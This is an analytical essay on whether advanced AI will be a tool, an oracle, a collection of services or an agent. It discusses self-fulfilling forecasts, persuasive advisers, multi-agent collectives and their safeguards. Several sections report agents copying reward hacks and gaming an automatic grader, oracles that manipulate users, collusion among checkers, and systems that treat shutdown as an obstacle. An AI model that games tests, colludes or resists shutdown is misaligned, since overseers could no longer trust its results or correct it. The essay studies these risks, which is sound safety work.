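In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) objects to treating superintelligence as a single mind of any type. He expects general ability to come from a large pool of services, which he defines as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. Some of these services develop new ones. If a company needs software for a task that no existing system can do, development services design, train and test it. None of them has to modify itself, and the new system needn't be able to build others.

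A service can act, and Drexler accepts that one can model an individual service as a rational agent, but he relies on the limits of its task for safety. When developers optimise a system for a task limited in space, time and scope, and penalise its use of computing resources, they tend to remove abilities the task does not need. He compares this to specialised vehicles, such as a race car that can't carry a busload of passengers.

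Medical research shows the difference between a service and a broad command. Drexler quotes a paper on value learning in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people as test subjects. He replies that it is hard to see why developers would train one system on all of cancer research. Separate services could model tumours, run experiments in particular laboratories and compare funding proposals. People would still approve clinical trials, as the law already requires.

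In chapter 6, Drexler argues that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent maximising a utility function. He says an individual service can trivially meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A translation program, for example, is a fixed function from one text to another. Greater intelligence improves its translations without giving it any plans for the world.

He then turns to combinations of services. There is no standard way to merge the utilities of several agents into one, and rational agents can produce an outcome that all of them like less than an available alternative. Services may also have opposed tasks, such as proposing plans and looking for flaws in them. A client can consult either service without the other, which would be impossible if they were one agent.

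This is a good argument against assuming that a collection of services must behave as a single maximiser. The three company directors illustrate it, since each had a consistent ranking but their votes went round in a circle. But a real company can pursue profit very effectively despite such inconsistencies, and a collection of services might also pursue one goal effectively. Drexler himself says that people could combine services into a unitary agent, and that the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". His point that fixed functions cannot negotiate with one another applies less well to services that have memory and can exchange messages.

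### A forecast that makes itself true

The claim that systems without goals have no motive to influence anyone can be tested on a very simple oracle, a forecaster that gets a score for accuracy and nothing else. A common score is the log loss. If the forecaster announces probability p for an event whose true probability is q, its expected loss is

L = −q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

A lower score is better. As long as the forecast doesn't affect the event, the forecaster does best by setting p = q, which means reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Developers train language models to minimize the same score.

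Now suppose that a bank is in trouble and a newspaper publishes the forecaster's estimate that a given depositor will withdraw their money. If it announces 20 per cent, most people stay calm and the chance really is 20 per cent. If it announces 99 per cent, depositors panic and the chance really is 99 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate. Their expected losses are:

- At 20 per cent: −0.2 · ln 0.2 − 0.8 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.50
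- At 99 per cent: −0.99 · ln 0.99 − 0.01 · ln 0.01 ≈ 0.06

The forecaster therefore gets a better score by causing the run. The score rewards certainty, regardless of what happens to the banks, so a self-fulfilling forecast of 1 per cent would score exactly as well as one of 99 per cent. In this case, the forecaster can get certainty only by starting a panic.

The general problem is the subject of work by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once it has made the forecast. In their own bank example, announcing a probability p of a run makes the actual probability

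f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under log loss, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent tie at about 0.33, and 60 per cent does worse at 0.67. But the forecaster can do better than all three by announcing 97 per cent, which makes the chance of a run about 94 per cent and lowers the expected loss to about 0.25. Among low forecasts, the best is between 5 and 6 per cent, with a loss of about 0.30. The forecaster therefore does best by causing a run and overstating its probability.

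Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the highest-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from making it. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the mismatch as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. Such a rule must penalise errors far more at some probabilities than at others. It still favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, so the forecaster keeps an incentive to choose between futures. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The simulations were toy models in which the effects of forecasts were randomly generated, so this figure is weak evidence about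 real forecasts.

These results apply to a forecaster that chooses its forecasts to get the best expected score and takes into account how they affect events. Such a forecaster is an agent, even though it only outputs numbers. Training a network on a fixed body of text creates no incentive to influence events, but developers could add one later by scoring a deployed model on events that its own forecasts had influenced. They could avoid creating that incentive, for instance by holding the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, or by using the consequence-invariant training discussed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

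Genewein and colleagues argue that a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text, though it has less control than an agent that can act directly. Even if its only goal is to minimise future prediction error, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions. For example, an oracle that answers a thousand questions a day and tries to keep its average error low would do better if people asked about the time of sunrise instead of elections, and each answer gives it a small opportunity to steer them that way.

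An oracle that tries to reduce its future error has a motive to influence people. But a system doesn't have that motive merely because it operates in a persistent world, where its outputs can affect its later inputs. A translation program's output may start a quarrel that leads to more letters for it to translate, but the program did not choose its words to cause that. To find out whether an oracle has such a motive, one has to know what its training rewarded and whether it considers the effects of its answers. Neither can be inferred from the fact that it produces only text.

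### Advice that does not need to persuade

Advice is a harder case than forecasting, because people ask for it in order to act on it. In chapter 25, Drexler agrees that an adviser optimised to produce results would be dangerous. It can produce results only if clients follow its advice, so it would learn to manipulate them, for example by understating costs and risks. He proposes optimising the adviser for the results its advice would have if the client accepted it.

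The difference can be written as two scores. Let V be the value of the outcome if the client accepts the advice, V₀ the value if the client refuses, and P the probability of acceptance:

- Optimised for results: P · V + (1 − P) · V₀
- Optimised for results given acceptance: V

Suppose refusing is worth 0. Plan A is worth 100, but it sounds unpleasant and only 30 per cent of clients would accept it. Plan B is worth 60, and 90 per cent would accept it. An adviser optimised for results would score an average of 30 by recommending plan A and 54 by recommending plan B, so it recommends B. It would score 90 if it described plan A misleadingly and raised acceptance to 90 per cent. Under Drexler's rule, plan A scores 100 and plan B scores 60 however the adviser describes them, so it recommends A and gains nothing by misleading anyone.

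*Superintelligence 16* illustrates the same distinction with a machine for increasing paperclip production. The machine could search for a message that would lead to many paperclips once someone read it, or for a plan that would yield many paperclips if someone carried it out. The second search ranks an excellent plan that nobody would agree to above a persuasive but inferior one.

Drexler adds that an adviser can offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks instead of recommending a single best plan. It can leave out any option that another beats on every count, and the client can choose among the rest.

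The argument works only if V is independent of how the adviser presents the plan, and in practice it may not be. Suppose developers estimate V from the results of clients who accepted. A treatment gives healthy clients ten extra years and sick clients four, with equal numbers of each. If everyone accepts, the average gain is seven years. Wording that deters sick clients raises the average to ten, although they would have benefited too, so the adviser would have a reason to influence who accepts. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection identified the underlying ambiguity about whether a tool predicts what would happen if people carried out an action or if the program recommended it. Drexler's rule needs the first prediction, made for the particular client who is asking.

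Wording can also affect how well people carry out a plan. An alarming description might make a client follow a diet more strictly, which would raise V itself. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* proposed choosing the plan first, as if the client were certain to follow it, and then expressing it according to fixed rules, but admitted that writing such rules would not be trivial. Another commenter doubted that this could work for questions with no simple answer, because an oracle has to choose what to say about them, and if that choice has large effects on the world, the oracle is "moonlighting as a sovereign".

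A system with no incentive to persuade can still produce a bad plan. If V measures the wrong thing, the best-scoring plan may achieve it in a way the client would hate, and the client may not notice. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding such plans depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

His rule doesn't help with the bank forecast either. A forecast that a run is 99 per cent likely gives depositors no proposal to accept or refuse, and publishing it is enough to influence them. To apply the rule, someone would have to ask the oracle a different question, such as what would happen if the central bank guaranteed all deposits. Even then, publishing the answer could start a run.

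The last condition concerns commercial incentives. Drexler warns that if developers compete for users and measure success by demand for a system's output, they will tend to select advice for its appeal, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. A company might train its adviser exactly as he recommends and still end up with one that is good at persuading customers, if it keeps whichever version brings them back most often.

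## Routes to superintelligence and collectives of limited systems

The form that a superintelligence takes will probably depend on how people arrive at it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers five routes:

- **Machine intelligence:** Developers write or train software that thinks as well as people do, then improve it. The result could be a tool, an oracle or an agent, depending on what they train it to do.
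- **Whole brain emulation:** Scientists scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working copy on a computer. The copy would be an agent, because it would keep the goals of the person they scanned.
- **Biological enhancement:** People become more intelligent, for example because parents select embryos. They would be agents too, though this route takes generations.
- **Brain–computer interfaces:** Implants connect a brain to machines. The person supplies the goals, so the combination is an agent even if the machine alone is a tool.
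- **Networks and organisations:** Better links between people and computers make the whole network more capable, which produces a collective.

Bostrom thought machine intelligence was the route most likely to reach superintelligence first. Genewein and colleagues start from AI that already matches an ordinary person and describe four ways it could become superintelligent: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents and recursive improvement. Several of these could happen at once.

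Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, a measure that counts more efficient algorithms as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to about 11. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

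If developers scaled up only the prediction of text, they would get a very knowledgeable predictor with no intended goals. But good human text may run out later this decade, and much of the replacement data would come from systems that act in simulations and learn from the results. The later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning, have already begun to use as much computing power as prediction, or more. Current scaling therefore tends to produce agents. It can also lead to a collective, since a million human-level systems running much faster than people might be superintelligent together.

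A new paradigm, such as a different kind of network or training procedure, could produce any of the forms, and Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. The improvements researchers are already pursuing are more informative about which form is likely. They include learning continually after release, planning with an internal model of the world and making reliable decisions in interactive environments, all of which matter more to an agent than to a system that answers one question at a time.

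### Automated research without a self-improving agent

In recursive improvement, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Genewein and colleagues use the term more broadly than the usual picture of an agent rewriting its own code. Systems can design better successors. They can also generate data for later systems to learn from, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess and Go from its own games. A collective can divide its work more efficiently and use the resources it saves to grow.

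How fast AI improves depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If ability A grows at 0.1 · A per year, starting from 1, it reaches about 2.5 after nine years. If it grows at 0.1 · A² per year, it reaches 10 after nine years and becomes infinite after ten. Real growth would hit some limit before then, such as the time it takes to build chips or run experiments, but nobody knows where that limit is.

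Drexler argues that superintelligence does not require a self-improving agent. He describes agents as "useful products, not necessary components". In his account, AI development services can take over AI research one task at a time. Because these services are themselves products of that research, the whole process can improve itself even though no single service does.

He also argues that an agent would have to be very good at AI development before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Developers could therefore use that skill beforehand to speed up their ordinary research. Confining the whole process to one agent would be harder to engineer and would perform no better.

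Drexler also denies that safety requires slowing this research down. People may delay it if they take part in each step, but they can set its objectives or monitor its results from outside the loop. That is plausible as long as they can still judge the results. Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most likely obstacles to recursive improvement, because nobody has a method of evaluating general ability that scales well beyond the human level.

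Existing tools support part of Drexler's case. Automated searches for better network designs and training settings contribute to AI research but have no goal beyond the search. But he shows only that developers could automate research without agents. Genewein and colleagues describe other systems that already carry out scientific research with considerable independence, and a developer might use one because it is quicker to set up.

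### How a patchwork could become general

Collectives are a third form of advanced AI, alongside tools and single agents, and one could arise without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility patchwork AGI, meaning human-level general ability that arises from many limited agents working together and that none of them has alone. They expect it to develop roughly as follows:

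1. Individual models have uneven abilities. One may reason about a hard scientific problem at the level of a PhD and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy task.
2. Developers give each agent its own tools and scaffold. This makes it better in one field, often at the expense of others, so different agents come to have complementary skills.
3. Common communication standards let agents find one another and pass on work.
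4. An orchestrating agent, or a market in which agents buy one another's services, sends each task to whichever agent does it best.
5. The network covers more and more kinds of task until it can do almost anything a person can.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse the trends. The fourth, an orchestrator, assigns these jobs and writes up the results.

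The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator. Either way, people might miss it, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can, across a wide range of fields. Some members might be human, hired by the collective for physical work or specialist advice.

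The economic argument is that the most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a day, of which 900 are routine, and a frontier model costs $1 per task while a small specialised model costs 5 cents. Sending everything to the frontier model costs $1,000 a day. Sending it only the 100 hard tasks, and the rest to the small model, costs $145. Savings like this create demand for many specialised agents and for software that chooses between them.

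This explains well why firms would use many models, but it doesn't show that general ability would come from combining them. The firm in the example still needs the frontier model for its hard tasks. If that model is already general, the specialists save money without adding ability. Falling prices also weaken the argument. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would cut the cost of a $1 task to about 6 cents in two years. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists might still be slightly cheaper, but a saving of a cent or two may not cover the cost of connecting and checking them.

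Collectives also have little real specialisation so far. According to Genewein and colleagues, their members are often the same general model with different instructions, and the benefit comes mostly from working in parallel.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A collective of this kind produced a major mathematical result in 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

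The agents all ran on one unreleased model, which OpenAI replaced with a further-trained version during the work. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own groups. On this problem, they sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

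People made many of the strategic decisions. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

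OpenAI started this work after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. Credit for the work is in dispute. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

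The result shows that a collective of AI agents can outdo a whole research field on a single problem. It is weaker evidence for patchwork AGI, because the agents were copies of one very capable model and had no complementary specialities. OpenAI also doesn't report a comparison with a single agent given the same computing power, so it is unclear how much the agents gained by working together.

### When a collective has goals of its own

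The Navier–Stokes agents pursued a goal people had given them. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility that a collective could have beliefs and motives that differ from its members'. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who discuss a puzzle about voting in their book *Group Agency* (2011).

Suppose three agents manage a company's investments. They will build a data centre only if it is affordable (P) and the company needs it (Q).

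| | Affordable (P) | Needed (Q) | Both (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority judgements contradict one another. The group has to overrule one of these judgements before it can act. If members vote on P and Q and software then draws the conclusion, the group will build the data centre, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. Someone who examined the agents one at a time would probably predict that the group wouldn't build it.

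A group that keeps its judgements consistent may therefore have to adopt some that most of its members reject. To have goals, a collective needs ways to remember what it has decided, resolve contradictions and get its members to act on the result. A corporation has all of these, and so might a group of agents with a shared record and an orchestrator. A market in which agents only trade with one another might have none.

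Drexler warns against attributing a will to every large system that seems to move in a particular direction. He accepts that a world full of AI services would tend to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its technology, as an agent with almost any goal would have reason to do. But he thinks attributing a will to such a system would be like attributing one to the global economy. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light. They arise from many local incentives, without an overall plan. For example, software firms protect their products because customers want reliable ones.

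The distinction affects how people could correct a collective. An agent that seeks more computing power may look for another source if someone cuts off the first, whereas a tropism should weaken once the incentive behind it is gone. Removing the incentive could still be very hard, as efforts to reduce pollution show. A collective could also develop an orchestrator that does plan ahead.

### Safeguards for a collective

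Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

- **Market design:** Agents trade in an environment separated from the open internet and the financial system, and people monitor every channel in or out. Each agent has an identity that ties it to a legal owner, and it puts down a deposit that it forfeits if it behaves maliciously. Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it rises suspiciously fast.
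- **Baseline agent safety:** Each agent must meet minimum standards before it can enter, such as resisting manipulation and shutting down on command. A shutdown must also reach any work that the agent has passed to others.
- **Monitoring and oversight:** Trained people and automated systems look for collusion and for clusters of agents whose joint ability suddenly jumps. The thresholds for intervening stay secret, so that agents cannot stay just below them.
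- **Regulation:** Laws assign responsibility for harm that a group causes, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and authorities prevent any group from gaining too much power or computing capacity.

The layers make up for one another's weaknesses only if they fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict between safety and usefulness, because the market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and each channel to that world could let something dangerous out. Agents might send people more approval requests than they could properly check. Anyone who took over the central infrastructure, whether a person or the collective itself, could switch the safeguards off.

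Much of this assumes a market, but the Navier–Stokes agents belonged to one company, and the safeguards OpenAI describes are monitoring and isolation. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose rules that might suit such a group better. A "governance graph" would specify who may act, what others can observe and which actions carry a penalty. They want these rules enforced while the agents are running, because agents that behave well individually may still drift into collusion. In the market studies they cite, language-model agents divided up products between themselves without being told to.

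Drexler is more optimistic about preventing collusion. He considers the objection that superintelligent systems assigned to check one another's answers would all agree to deceive people. He argues that such an agreement is easiest to keep when the systems are few and similar, deal with one another repeatedly, and can see what the others do. Developers can make collusion harder by using many different systems, rewarding some for finding faults in the others' proposals, erasing their memories between problems, and telling each only what it needs to know.

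The number of systems matters because one honest critic may be enough to expose a deception. If each critic has a 90 per cent chance of going along with the deception, independently of the others, ten critics will all do so 35 per cent of the time and fifty only 0.5 per cent of the time. But if the critics are identical copies that always make the same choice, fifty are no better than one, and the deception succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

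### How cheating spreads between agents

Experiments with current models have begun to test these safeguards. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. An agent could pass only by breaking a rule in its instructions, which Vaid counted as cheating. In teams, agents could also see their teammates' submissions and, in most experiments, whether the system had accepted them.

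These are some of the results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning against it | 82% |
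| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

A third of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, saying that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and whose instructions lacked the sentence.

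Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

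The results are a serious problem for safeguards that test agents one at a time. An agent that cheated 7 per cent of the time alone might pass an entry test and then cheat almost every time in a team. Monitoring also helped less than one would expect. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, and a third of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

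Most of Vaid's teams consisted of copies of one model that could see one another's work, conditions that Drexler says favour collusion, so the experiments don't refute him. They also give some support to two of Drexler's remedies. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, most of the effect of having seen an accepted cheat disappeared. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models resist may depend on the setting.

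But the agents in these experiments never needed to make an agreement. Each could follow the example it saw, and an honest teammate did not stop the others the way a single defector can break up a conspiracy. Seeing honest teammates fail also encouraged some cheating. When agents saw six teammates fail and had no cheat to copy, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

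Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw cheating arise unprompted in a simulated research community of 100 agents, which they had asked to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter that quotes their paper, the agents had correctly solved 37 of the problems after 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and a method for exploiting it spread through their shared library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

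The agents were told not to cheat, and only 14 per cent did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About a quarter of the agents audited the work, boycotted it or filed complaints. Nobody was monitoring the complaint box, as the commenter skybrian points out in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. A single case study cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a collective can produce false results even when most of its members are honest, and that members who object need someone to listen to them.

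People can also misuse a collective whose members each behave acceptably. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Claude for a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces, which they gave to other copies of Claude. This is a problem for Drexler's advice to tell each system only what it needs to know. Withholding information makes it harder for systems to conspire, but also harder for any of them to notice that they are contributing to something harmful.

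## Whether high capability requires agency

Tools and oracles are an alternative to agents only if they can be about as capable. Several writers argue that they can't, because a system without goals will learn and reason less well than one with goals. If so, a developer who tries to build a superintelligent oracle will either fail to reach superintelligence or end up with an agent. A system that cannot act will obviously be worse at tasks like driving a car, but whether it will also be worse at answering questions is disputed.

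### An agent can behave like a tool

The writer Gwern Branwen defends this claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, alongside an economic argument about competition. The first version is so short that Branwen calls it a trivial proof. An agent can decline to do anything except answer, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. Where acting doesn't help, the agent does as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it does better. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and V(s) the performance of strategy s, then

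max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T

The inequality holds for the best strategy in each set, but training may not find that strategy. Branwen therefore adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration.

A hypothetical crop forecaster illustrates the second condition. It scores 10 points per forecast with its present method. Exploring other methods would lose it 100 points but raise its score to 12 points per forecast, so it would need 50 forecasts to recover the loss. If it makes only 30, it ends up 40 points worse off than if it had never explored.

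The first condition is harder to meet when important events are rare. A system that managed epidemics would encounter few of them, and it might take decades to learn which interventions did harm. Branwen concedes that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and recommends it mainly for learning to control complex things.

Even when both conditions hold, the proof allows for the best tools and the best agents to be equally intelligent, as Branwen notes. They would not be equally safe, because an agent that matches a tool by only answering questions could also do something else, and it limits itself to answering questions only as long as it judges that to be the better strategy.

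### Choosing what to compute, read and test

Branwen's second argument is that a system able to make good choices about its own learning will outperform one that has to take its data and computing steps as given. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. It can also select the examples it would learn most from, or the next experiment to run.

A system that can choose its own tests may need far fewer of them. Suppose engineers want to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature at which a new plastic softens, and they know only that it lies somewhere in a range of 1,000 degrees. A system that chooses its own tests can try the middle of the range, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat. It needs ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs a thousand or more. In favourable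 cases like this one, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to ε is proportional to log(1/ε) if the system chooses its tests and to 1/ε if it doesn't.

Random data may also omit the examples a system most needs. Branwen gives the example of a robot arm that has to grip an object. Gripping takes a long, precise sequence of movements, so a data set of random movements would probably contain no successful grips for a system to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which according to Branwen made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by generating its own data, playing against itself and exploring positions that never came up in human games.

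This is good evidence that choosing data improves learning, but weaker evidence that a capable system must have goals in the world. The halving procedure is a few lines of code and has no goals for the plastic. Developers or a separate program can also choose the data, so the trained model doesn't have to.

AlphaGo's first stage was limited by its data as well as by its inability to act. A system that predicts human moves mostly learns to play as well as humans. AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of natural protein structures, so human skill did not limit its accuracy. Prediction can therefore produce superhuman ability wherever there are many records of what actually happened. Branwen's argument is stronger for problems that nobody has solved and no record covers, such as how to run a new kind of factory.

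### Whether an oracle needs goals in order to think

*Superintelligence 15* quotes an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that even an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Very few of the possible ways to arrange the contents of a computer's memory produce superintelligent answers. To reach one, the system has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data and pick one answer from an immense number of possibilities. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because they don't notice it in their own thinking. Someone who answers "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel any desire, but they have looked at a watch they bought, using a skill they began learning as an infant.

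Finding good answers takes a great deal of steering, but a system can steer its computation without preferring one state of the world to another. A pocket calculator picks one correct answer out of billions and has no preferences. A program that searches for proofs ranks its own next steps, for example by trying a short line of argument before a long one, but it has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off unless it also ranks outcomes such as "the proof gets found".

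Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence, which he thinks the standard definitions of superintelligence confuse. Acquiring knowledge and improving source code, two of the activities on Yudkowsky's list, belong to learning. Developers can run the learning process themselves and then release a system that only applies what it has learned. Language models fit this description fairly well. They gain most of their knowledge by predicting text, without acting on anything, and their weights normally stay fixed while they answer questions.

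The distinction becomes less useful when a system thinks by acting. Branwen denies that a hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. A model that works on a problem by searching the web, running programs and renting processors directs its computation through actions in the outside world. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls an extreme case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to get more processing power. The reply to Yudkowsky is therefore convincing for an oracle with a fixed allocation of computing power, but much less so for one that can obtain more.

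### Long tasks and persistence

In 2023, people pointed out that language models showed little sign of wanting anything, and asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects. He argued that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact".

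Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People don't think an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they would start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects in the real world keep running into surprises, so a system will seldom finish one unless it keeps returning to its target.

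He adds that the target may not be the one developers trained the system to pursue. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. A system that has become very good at overcoming obstacles may also treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

One objection is that the persistence may belong to a larger system that includes the model. Suppose a builder asks an oracle how to put up a bridge, reports that a flood has washed away the foundations, and asks what to do next. Together they overcome each obstacle, but the oracle would help just as readily with a demolition. A software scaffold could replace the builder and keep querying the oracle, which would make the combined system an agent in Soares's sense. The objection therefore doesn't refute him, but it shows that the goal can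 be written in text that people can read and change. His warning about unintended targets applies more directly when the persistence comes from training.

A critical reviewer, writing beneath the essay, agrees that the ability to carry out long tasks is linked to wanting but denies that this makes disaster inevitable. A system could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first whenever the two conflict. The reviewer also mentions keeping people in the loop, which would limit the system's ability to carry out long tasks autonomously.

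Some evidence supports the part of Soares's argument about obstacles. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tested models on simple exercises for traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on an adaptability exercise borrowed from developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, and adapting to a changed puzzle is very different from resisting shutdown. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models took more actions, so the systems that now complete long tasks may still pursue a single goal much less consistently than Soares's argument suggests.

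### Prediction as an intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argues that intelligence and agency can come from different parts of a system. He compares himself with Olga Liashchuk, who can walk with a 300-kilogram yoke. Barak is far weaker, but driving a forklift makes him stronger than she is without adding any aims to his own.

In the same way, he suggests, a model trained to continue text can supply intelligence to whoever uses it. Nearly any written problem can be treated as a text to continue, so a model that predicts text better is also better at solving problems in general. When Barak wrote, developers used the vast majority of their computing power for this kind of training. Goals were added afterward by means such as a prompt or a little further training. He concludes that many agents with competing aims could share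 the same model, which makes a single dominant agent less likely, though he does not claim that this would be safer.

A predictor can also imitate an agent. An essay published by the AI company Conjecture calls such models simulators and compares them to the laws of physics. Someone could use those laws to calculate what a goal-directed person will do next, but the laws don't share the person's goal. Barak likewise says that GPT can be prompted to act as an agent, or "play one on TV." A simulated agent can still do harm if it controls a real bank account, but the underlying intelligence has no goal of its own.

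The later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as prediction, or more, so by that measure they are no longer the thin layer Barak described. Developers also train some models specifically to act. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an OpenAI insider who says the company trains its Codex models together with the scaffold that runs them.

### What reinforcement learning adds to prediction

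Computing power is a poor measure of what training achieves, however. Since 2025, researchers have tried to find out directly whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it already has. Most of them let the original model try each problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

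1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, so repeated attempts help distinguish a model that rarely succeeds from one that cannot succeed. If the original model catches up after enough attempts, it could already solve the problems.

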